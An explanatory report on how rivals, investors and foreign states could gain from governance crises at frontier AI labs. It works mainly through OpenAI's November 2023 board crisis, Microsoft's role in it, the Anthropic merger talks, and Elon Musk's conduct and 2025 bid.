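# Could Competitors or Foreign States Exploit a Governance Crisis at an AI Lab?

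## What is a governance crisis at an AI lab, and what could an outsider gain from it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. A governance crisis is a period when people dispute or cannot tell who runs the lab, or when many of its key people may leave. Rival companies, investors and governments have reasons to take an interest because the lab may then be easier to hire from, buy into, spy on or discredit.

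The standard example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. That episode included all three forms a governance crisis can take.

A board conflict is a fight among directors, or between directors and the chief executive, over who decides. Hetzner reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (2023) that OpenAI's directors fired Altman with barely any explanation. In a mass resignation, so many people leave, or credibly threaten to, that the company may be unable to keep operating. By Hetzner's account, such a threat ended the revolt against Altman. In a leadership vacuum, nobody has settled authority. For five days after Altman's firing, OpenAI's staff and customers could not know who would be in charge a week later.

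Ordinary turnover is not a governance crisis, even when it makes news. In February 2026 several safety researchers quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week and gave public warnings, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026), but they left as individuals and both companies kept their leaders. The departure of Dario and Daniela Amodei from OpenAI in December 2020 is harder to classify. OpenAI went on without any public crisis, but the Amodeis founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals, which shows that a small departure can hurt a company more than a widely publicized one.

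### Boards and control

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the board's management or direction. Directors seldom run the company from day to day. Shareholders normally choose them, and their main job is to hire and fire top managers and to "monitor them in between", as the governance scholar Charles Elson put it in Fox Business' *Get on Board*. They owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet those duties, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. An outsider who dislikes a board's decision therefore has little hope of getting a judge to reverse it, and does better to persuade or replace the directors.

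Controlling a company means being able to choose most of its directors. The usual way is to own most of the shares. Frontier labs have separated voting power from financial stakes in several ways.

When a nonprofit controls a company, a charity with no owners picks the board. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held only 26% of the operating company and Microsoft held roughly 27%. But the Foundation alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

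A trust here is a group of people who hold voting power to serve a purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial stake in the company and who select and remove some of its directors. Anthropic has since announced that the trust's appointees make up a majority of the board.

Founders usually keep control through shares that carry extra votes, and Anthropic's founders have such a share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before first selling shares to the public, provides for a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing to mean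 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over once enough founders leave. If he is right, a wave of founder departures would change who controls Anthropic.

Legal control of a lab also doesn't guarantee practical control. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not keep him out because its staff had a good outside option, a guaranteed job at Microsoft. An outside option is what a person or company can get by walking away.

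### Why frontier labs are unusually exposed

Much of a frontier lab's value lies in a small group of researchers, probably a few hundred people. The best are so scarce that competition for them drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). This gave them great leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. A frontier lab might struggle to survive the loss of a few dozen employees, which most large companies could absorb without much trouble.

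Most of the remaining value is in files. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The researchers also know which experiments failed, how to keep a long training run stable, and what the next model will do differently. A rival can legally get some of this knowledge by hiring them, but it would have to steal the weights.

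Frontier labs also depend on their competitors. They need far more money and computing power than most young companies, and few firms can supply either at that scale. Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Google has its own frontier lab. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic has signed agreements for computing capacity with Amazon, with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, and with the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX now owns xAI, another competitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Its contract with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX could therefore end part of Anthropic's computing supply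 during a crisis, though it would give up about $15 billion a year in revenue. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is also reportedly developing models to compete with Anthropic's, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*.

The holders of Anthropic's non-voting stock are mainly its strategic business partners, so these partners have less formal power than their money might suggest. Their leverage comes from chips and contracts, which may put more pressure on a company short of computing power than a hostile vote would.

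The last source of exposure is the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors must go further in safety and security decisions and put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the original plan, credits these terms to concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from OpenAI.

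By design, a board with such duties may lawfully do something that costs its investors a great deal of money. A serious dispute over what the mission requires is therefore always possible, and an outsider can take either side while sounding principled. At an ordinary company, the directors would quickly dismiss a competitor who urged them to slow down for the public good.

### Five things to gain

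The quickest gain for an outsider is staff. During OpenAI's crisis, Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave, and gave an address for their CVs. Such an offer costs almost nothing to make, and it can unsettle even employees who don't accept it.

Customers and contracts move more slowly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and by early April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year, according to Futurum Group. Buyers of that size tend to ask whether a supplier will be stable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections, because of its dispute with the Pentagon, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). That dispute is about military uses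 of AI, not who runs Anthropic, but customers would probably respond to a boardroom fight in much the same way.

Control can mean buying the whole company, holding a block of votes or seats on the board, or just having a say in who becomes the next chief executive. Stock markets have made some of this easier to attempt. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anyone can now buy its shares, except the special shares that carry most of the power.

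A lab's secrets include its model weights, training methods, unreleased results and security details. A crisis might weaken the lab's control over all of them, as staff leave in a hurry and managers attend to other things.

An outsider can also gain from damage to the lab's reputation or political standing, even if it takes nothing from the lab, and that damage can last for years. After Altman's brief removal, questions about OpenAI's governance shadowed his efforts to raise billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Political standing is harder to measure. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI's outspoken researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

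Rivals, investors and states do not want the same things from this list:

| Possible gain | Rival labs | Investors | States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | A main aim | Little use, unless the investor runs its own lab | Useful for building a domestic industry |
| Customers and contracts | A main aim | Against their interest if they own shares in the lab | Of interest mainly as a customer seeking better terms |
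| Control | Attractive, but hard to get past competition regulators | A main aim | A government may want it over labs at home; abroad, it may meet foreign investment review, a power to block or set conditions on foreign purchases |
| Secrets | Valuable, but theft brings legal risk | Some trading value, also with legal risk | A main aim for foreign intelligence services |
| Damage to reputation or standing | Helps with sales, hiring and lobbying | Helps only those who want to buy cheaply or have bet on a fall | Helps a foreign state slow a competitor, or a home government win a dispute |

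An actor that fits two categories is the hardest to predict. A company that both owns part of a lab and competes with it loses money on its shares if the lab collapses, but it may gain more by hiring the lab's staff. Early in a crisis, such a company will probably want the lab to survive. If survival starts to look unlikely, its interests can reverse within days.

### Exploiting a crisis and provoking one

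Exploiting a crisis means gaining from one that began for other reasons, while provoking a crisis means deliberately starting one or making it worse. Benioff's offer was exploitation because he made it after OpenAI's board had acted, and nobody has shown that he had any part in the board's decision. Other cases are harder to classify. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who left OpenAI, and in Hetzner's view this forced the board to act. Such a promise exploits a crisis and also changes its course. Whether it counts as provocation depends on what the person making it intended.

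Provocation is hard to prove, partly because it depends on intent. An accuser would have to show that the outsider wanted a crisis, that the outsider's act reached the people who made the decisions, and that the crisis would not have happened anyway. The last is usually the hardest to show, because labs have plenty of quarrels that no outsider caused.

Curi reported that in 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. These events can be explained without any outside involvement. If a rival or a foreign state had amplified the criticism, its contribution would have been hard to distinguish from sincere dissent and even harder to measure.

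The methods are also mostly legal and ordinary. Companies recruit from competitors, shareholders write critical letters, and people with grievances sue. Each of these acts looks the same from outside whether or not the person behind it wants the company to collapse. Exploitation tends to leave public traces, such as job offers and share purchases, but evidence of intent is usually in private messages, which seldom become public unless a court or an investigator compels their release. The people involved also have their own motives when they assign blame. An executive who has just lost half a team, for example, would rather blame a rival than his own management.

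### Three grades of evidence

Claims about outsiders and crises therefore need sorting by the strength of their evidence. A claim is documented if it rests on a court exhibit, an official finding or a record of similar weight. A securities filing qualifies for facts about a company's own share structure, because false statements in it carry legal liability. Documented claims can still be disputed. For example, in August 2026 a federal district court ruled that the US government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a divided appeals panel let the designation stand, and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

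A claim is alleged if it comes from a party with an interest in the matter, or from a press report that rests on unnamed sources and that no document has yet confirmed. A single event can involve claims of different grades. Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, but each side's account of the reasons is only alleged. The company cited a breach of trust, while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

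A claim is inferred if it rests on analogy with other industries and nobody has shown it for a frontier lab. One example is the claim that a lab is easier to steal from while its leaders are fighting. Some inferences are more credible than some allegations. An inference's credibility depends on whether the other industry resembles a frontier lab in the respect that matters, which for theft would be how easily someone can copy and remove what is valuable.

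## What did outsiders do during OpenAI's crisis of November 2023?

The public record of these five days is unusually full because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder whose company xAI competes with it, later sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. A federal jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but by then the case had made private texts, internal emails and sworn testimony public. The record is slanted, because Musk's side chose its exhibits to support its claims, as GeekWire pointed out after reviewing more than 200 documents, and most of the witnesses had money or a reputation at stake. The texts and emails from that week are the best evidence, since the people who wrote them did not yet know how the crisis would end. Testimony the same people gave two years later is weaker, especially about their motives.

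### Friday to Wednesday

At noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board told Altman it had dismissed him. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They removed Brockman from the board the same day.

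Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It learned of Sam Altman's firing from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the directors had picked as interim chief executive. GeekWire reported that she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Nadella thought a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was the largest investor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

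The first resignations came within hours, before any outsider had made a public offer. Brockman quit, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers. In an email that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman, promising to resign too.

Microsoft began preparing on Saturday. At 7:42 a.m. Nadella texted Altman to ask for a call and said he had an idea. At 8:25 p.m., about 32 hours after Altman's dismissal, Nadella sent him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and could file them when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. He added that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman in whatever way he needed. Altman replied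 "kk". The American Bazaar, reporting Nadella's later testimony, said the legal work took 24 hours.

OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger that same weekend, and some of OpenAI's customers started looking for another supplier. The Decoder relayed a claim, without a named source, that more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, though they had not necessarily left OpenAI. Nadella testified that he spent part of those days assuring Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud business, so it stood to lose sales as well as its investment.

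On Sunday the directors declined to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and the company extended the promise to anyone else who left OpenAI. In his deposition, Nadella called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for them to go to a competitor. At the trial he said he had wanted to keep them from going to Google, xAI, or a new company of Altman's own.

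Benioff's offer from Salesforce was open only to OpenAI researchers who had already resigned. It promised to match their cash pay and equity, but it was much less attractive than Microsoft's because Salesforce was not training frontier models. A researcher who accepted would probably have lost access to the largest computers, and would have had no assurance that any colleagues were coming too. Microsoft was offering the same team, under the same leaders, with a cloud company's computing power.

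On Monday nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Early press reports had only about 500 signatures because people kept adding their names during the day. The final number was probably a little over 750, the figure given in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, or about 97% of OpenAI's 770 or so employees. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed a petition to reinstate him, and Murati told Scott about it, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Microsoft was therefore getting news of the board's divisions from one of OpenAI's top executives.

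On Tuesday Altman negotiated the terms of his return and consulted Microsoft by text about who should sit on the new board. OpenAI announced the result late that night, early on Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast. Altman would return as chief executive, but without a board seat for the time being. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four sitting directors to stay.

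### What Microsoft wanted from the new board

The first public version of Tuesday's text thread had the candidates' names blacked out, but an unredacted copy became public during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire reported on each name. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. He proposed Bing Gordon, a venture investor, but Nadella noted Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had served on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in his testimony that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

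Microsoft's executives also suggested 13 or 14 candidates of their own, by The American Bazaar's count. None joined the board at first, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had proposed, became a director in March 2024. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, given that Altman's future would depend on him. When Altman answered that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could live with that, Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

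In his defence, Nadella testified at the trial that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. The texts fit the first claim reasonably well, since they show Altman asking whether a particular candidate would be acceptable. The second claim is legally correct. Nadella conceded that Microsoft could have done nothing if the board had ignored it, and the choice of Summers suggests that Microsoft's executives did not get everything they wanted.

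But the legal right to ignore Microsoft gave the directors little leverage that Tuesday, because Microsoft had jobs waiting for almost all of OpenAI's employees. Altman was also negotiating with the board and would need Microsoft's money and computing power as soon as he returned, so he had good reason to drop a name Microsoft disliked before the directors considered it. GeekWire called the result "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems fair, though nobody has shown that Greene or Gordon would otherwise have joined the board.

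Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested as directors had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. This was a sensible aim for an investor, but it was narrower than the mission of the nonprofit whose directors he was helping to choose.

### Who called whom about a merger with Anthropic?

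Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's directors approached four executives about running the company, including Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She wrote that the directors raised a merger as part of their effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. The Information had earlier broken the news in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Both reports say the board made the approach, but they come from the same outlet and so are not independent.

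Sutskever gave a less definite account in his deposition on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. He remembered a call among the directors, on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, in which Toner told them about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He testified that the Anthropic participants were excited but raised practical problems, and that the talks ended almost at once. He said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal.

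Toner disputed parts of this in public soon after the transcript came out, and Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reprinted her post. The jury later saw a recording of her own deposition, which Lopatto (2026) covered from the courtroom. Their accounts compare as follows:

| Point | Sutskever (under oath) | Toner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Did not know whether Toner contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her | Denied, in her public post, that she made the call happen |
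| The plan | Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership | Testified that the board discussed a merger, and also Amodei as chief executive |
| Other directors' views | "A lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all | Denied, in her public post, that the others supported a merger; testified that it was "an option worth considering" among difficult ones |

The two agree that the board and Anthropic talked and that a merger was briefly a real possibility. Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed the meeting again at the trial. Their disagreement over support for it may be smaller than it looks, because a director who thinks a merger is worth considering can easily seem supportive to a colleague who hates the idea.

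It is still unclear who made the first contact. Sutskever had been on the call with Anthropic, but he knew how it came about only from what Toner told the board. Toner denied arranging it and named nobody else. Another director, a go-between or Anthropic might have arranged it. If Anthropic called first, it tried to take over a competitor within about two days of the start of that company's crisis, rather than merely responding to a desperate competitor's call.

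OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November. The lawyer pointed out that Toner had worked with Open Philanthropy, a funder then associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever replied that he had heard speculation about such contacts but nothing definitive. His answer is not evidence that Anthropic had any part in the decision to fire Altman.

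Sutskever did not know what the practical problems were. One may have been Microsoft's effective veto, which came from its share of the investment and from a 2019 internal OpenAI memo, found by GeekWire among the exhibits, that gave OpenAI's investors approval rights over any merger. The Decoder suggested another possible problem: Google and Amazon held stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic. A merger with Anthropic would have put Microsoft's main AI partner into a company part-owned by Microsoft's two largest cloud competitors. Microsoft seems unlikely to have agreed to this, although no witness has said that this was the obstacle.

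### Why the letter was a credible threat

Microsoft calculated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella confirmed in his deposition. This included matching employees' pay and their unvested equity, which is shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned. The sum averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though senior researchers would have received far more than office staff. The average would be higher if Microsoft expected to hire only part of the company.

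The $25 billion cost was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but only a little over a quarter of the $92 billion return that Smith had projected in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. Paying it to keep the team could make commercial sense if Microsoft would otherwise lose most of that return, so OpenAI's directors had reason to take the offer seriously.

An offer like this changes what each employee expects the others to do. Suppose an employee's shares are worth V if everyone stays and V × (1 − s) if a fraction s of colleagues leave. If the best job elsewhere is worth W, the employee does better by leaving once V × (1 − s) falls below W, which happens when s is greater than 1 − W/V.

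If V is $32 million and the best job elsewhere without Microsoft is worth $8 million, an employee gains by leaving only after more than 75% of the staff, or about 578 people, have gone. Every employee faces the same calculation, so nobody wants to be among the first few hundred to leave, and the company can hold together even if most of its staff are angry.

Now Microsoft promises to match everything. If the trouble of moving and some doubt about the promise reduce its value to $30 million, an employee gains by leaving once about 6% of the staff, or roughly 48 people, have gone. Several had already resigned on Friday night, and many more had told Altman that they would. The $8 million and $30 million figures are invented, and the value of real shares would not fall in a straight line, but any offer close to V brings the threshold near zero.

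Employees also needed to know what their colleagues intended, and they could see the letter's list of names growing. Signing was much safer than resigning, because the board could hardly punish 97% of the company. Most signers probably hoped never to move to Microsoft. If the board gave in, they would keep their jobs and shares, and Altman would return.

Salesforce's offer could not have had the same effect because it required researchers to resign first and gave them no assurance that the team would stay together.

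Microsoft also had a good fallback if OpenAI collapsed, because its agreements gave it rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella had told the podcaster Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He said at the trial that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in it if OpenAI imploded. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has worked closely with Musk, took the remark to mean complete control and called it "terrifying", according to Robertson and colleagues.

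A threat to destroy a company works only on directors who want it to survive, and OpenAI's board was unusual in this respect. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her position was defensible at a nonprofit with a duty to humanity and none to investors, and if all the directors had held it, they might have withstood the letter. Sutskever disagreed with her. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but he did not think the company was in such circumstances then.

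Microsoft's offer also weakened Toner's argument. If the staff left, they would continue OpenAI's work inside Microsoft, with a licence to much of the same technology, and the nonprofit board would have no authority over them. The directors could still let the company collapse, but that would probably do little for safety.

On this reading, the board approached Anthropic to find an outside option of its own. A merger would have supplied a chief executive and a second team of researchers, so the directors could have withstood the loss of some staff. Once the talks failed, they had no comparable alternative.

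### Did outsiders decide the outcome?

Musk alleged that Microsoft helped to engineer a "coup", according to California Insider. Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, People Matters reported. But he told the court that he had needed to be the adult in the room and to get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return, according to The American Bazaar. It is therefore well documented that Microsoft wanted Altman back, or at least wanted to keep him away from its competitors. It is much less certain whether the board would have held out without Microsoft's intervention, because evidence also supports three other explanations for why it gave in.

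Staff loyalty to Altman clearly came before Nadella's public offer, since the resignations on Friday and the promises of more preceded it by two days. Murati, the board's own choice of interim chief executive, did not side with the board either. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back. Toner thought Murati's position was decisive. In her deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". Toner had an interest in blaming a colleague who changed sides, but her point is plausible. Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the case against Altman, and staff might have divided if the two had defended the decision together.

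Loyalty does not easily explain 97% of employees signing, since few chief executives are so well liked that nearly every employee would follow them. Money was probably part of the reason. OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of their shares to investors in a sale led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, when the company was valued at between $80 billion and $90 billion. The Decoder expected much of that value to disappear if Altman stayed away, so even an employee who had no opinion of him could sign to protect the price of the shares. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his own equity that weekend, but he is only one witness and hardly a typical employee. The share sale gave staff a reason to want Altman back, and they could safely insist on his return because of Microsoft's offer.

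The board's silence made all of this worse. It had a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, but in public it said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Employees were dissatisfied with the explanations they got. Nadella, whose first concern was whether there had been fraud or a security problem, testified that he never received a clear explanation. Murati said the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, and he had expected staff not to feel strongly either way.

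A fuller explanation might have won over some staff, or at least made them wait. It might also have exposed how much of the memo rested on what Murati had told Sutskever. The directors were in a difficult position, but they had chosen when to dismiss Altman and could have prepared for the questions that followed.

The timing suggests that Nadella's public offer mattered. On Sunday, after two days of resignations, threats and negotiation, the directors still picked Shear over Altman. Nadella made the offer that night, and by Tuesday they had given way. But the letter appeared and Sutskever changed sides within about a day of the offer, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. Microsoft's private preparations probably had less influence on the board. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about the plan to take in OpenAI's staff.

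Without Microsoft, Altman could still have started a new company, as Nadella feared he might. But he would have needed time to raise money and find computing power, and employees who followed him would have had to give up their shares for a company that did not exist yet. The board might then have had weeks to explain itself and persuade people to stay. It might still have lost, because it had misjudged its staff so badly. Most likely, insiders started the revolt and Microsoft made it almost unanimous and very fast.

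### What each outsider kept

Microsoft gained the most, mainly because OpenAI stayed intact and remained its partner. It did not have to spend the $25 billion, and it got a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024. Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, while Desmond-Hellmann is still on the board.

The larger sums came later, and the crisis did not create them. The Next Web put the value of OpenAI's for-profit company at $852 billion around the time of the trial, which makes Microsoft's 27% stake worth about $230 billion. Microsoft had been expecting a very large return since before the crisis, and in November 2023 it protected its chance to earn that return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the target was in planning documents from early 2023.

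By May 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their agreement so that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was no longer exclusive and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

Salesforce got publicity from its offer to hire OpenAI researchers, but no researcher is widely known to have accepted. Within two days, Altman's return removed the main reason to accept.

Anthropic did not merge with OpenAI, but it reportedly received more than 100 enquiries from worried OpenAI customers. Some of them may have kept Anthropic as a second supplier after OpenAI recovered, since the weekend had shown how quickly OpenAI could fail. Nobody appears to have published figures separating these customers from the many who came to Anthropic later for other reasons.

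## Can a rival provoke or prolong a crisis?

Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic reacted to a crisis that OpenAI's own board had started. But after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company alleged in counterclaims that he had tried "every tool available" to harm it (OpenAI, 2025). Musk says he is defending a charity from people who got rich at its expense. By OpenAI's account, he left its board in February 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control of the company or merge it into his carmaker, Tesla. He set up xAI in March 2023 but did not announce it until July.

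Nobody has shown that Musk had any part in Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The following Tuesday, he shared a letter that claimed to come from unhappy OpenAI employees and accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. "These seem like concerns worth investigating," he wrote to his more than 200 million followers. OpenAI calls the letter a widely recognised hoax. The post had no visible effect, since Altman agreed the terms of his return the same day. Unlike Microsoft, Musk had made no offer that would change what OpenAI's staff or directors stood to lose.

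### A friend inside OpenAI

Shivon Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016, unpaid, for about ten hours a week. She also went to work at several of Musk's companies. In 2018, after Musk had left OpenAI's board, she texted him to ask whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. She added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he would try to recruit several OpenAI employees for Tesla, as Gold reported in *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*.

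The wording is hard to explain innocently. Musk wanted to hire OpenAI's staff, and he chose to keep getting information from someone OpenAI trusted. But Zilis was an adviser when she sent that text and did not become a director until 2020. Musk was also still a donor, and OpenAI says Altman kept him informed about fundraising through 2018, so he could probably have learned some of what Zilis told him by asking OpenAI.

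At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers in effect accused Zilis of being Musk's covert liaison. They used messages that appeared to show her keeping him informed of the company's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They also alleged that she knew, while still a director, that he was planning a competitor. Zilis testified that once she joined the board she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk, Local News Matters reported. When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said she had an allegiance to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

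Her denial is hard to check because she and Musk were close. He is the father of her four children. The first two were born in 2021, when she was already a director, and she had signed an agreement to keep his role confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story. Brockman testified that she had called the relationship platonic and that the board therefore let her stay, though a stricter conflict-of-interest rule would have required her to leave.

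Her voting record is some evidence that she did not take instructions from Musk. She voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which Musk now describes as the point when the other founders "stole the charity". A director following his instructions would probably have voted against it. The vote is much weaker evidence about whether she passed on information, because she could have done that however she voted.

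Zilis left OpenAI's board in 2023. Hinchliffe reported in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (2026) that she texted a friend that there was nothing to be done when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and will recruit from OpenAI. She later joined Musk's lawsuit as a plaintiff, then withdrew before the trial. Nobody has shown that anything she told Musk caused or worsened a crisis at OpenAI. Recruitment is the only use he is known to have had in mind for what she told him.

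Musk also asked for information openly. A few weeks after he incorporated xAI, his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, saying that Musk was a former donor and director who feared Microsoft was taking advantage of it. OpenAI alleges that Musk did not mention his new company, and that when OpenAI asked for the usual limits on how he could use the documents, his lawyer said it would "regret this conversation". Two weeks after Musk got access, he criticised OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft on national television. This is only OpenAI's side of the story. A charity is exposed to such requests in a way that an ordinary company is not, because a former donor has a respectable reason to ask for documents that nobody would give to a competitor.

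### An offer that did not need to succeed

By the autumn of 2024 the public knew that OpenAI might restructure. The nonprofit would exchange its economic interest in the operating company for shares in a new public benefit corporation. On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer, acting for xAI and a group of investment firms, sent the board a letter offering $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's assets. The bidders set a deadline of 10 May and asked for access to OpenAI's books and records, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman turned the offer down on social media the day it was made, and the board rejected it unanimously on 14 February.

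An offer like this can cause trouble even if nobody expects the board to accept it, because the restructuring required a valuation of the nonprofit's interest. A charity's directors should not give up its assets for less than they are worth, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were discussing the plan with OpenAI. If the nonprofit's interest is worth N and the whole company is worth V, the nonprofit should receive a fraction N/V of the new shares.

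Musk's complaint of November 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Suppose an appraiser valued the nonprofit's interest at $40 billion, a figure invented for this example. The nonprofit would then receive about 25% of the shares. If the attorneys general instead used the $97.4 billion that Musk offered in a letter, which cost very little to write, the nonprofit would receive 62%. The share left for Microsoft, other investors and employees would fall by about half, from 75% to 38%.

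Musk's lawyer also announced the group would match or exceed any higher bid. If OpenAI had settled on a higher figure, it might have had to explain why it would not accept even more from Musk.

The board had good answers to this. OpenAI said that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. The directors could also refuse to sell to anyone, since their duty was to the mission. Musk was bidding for control of OpenAI as well as a share of its profits, so an appraiser could reasonably treat part of his price as a payment for control.

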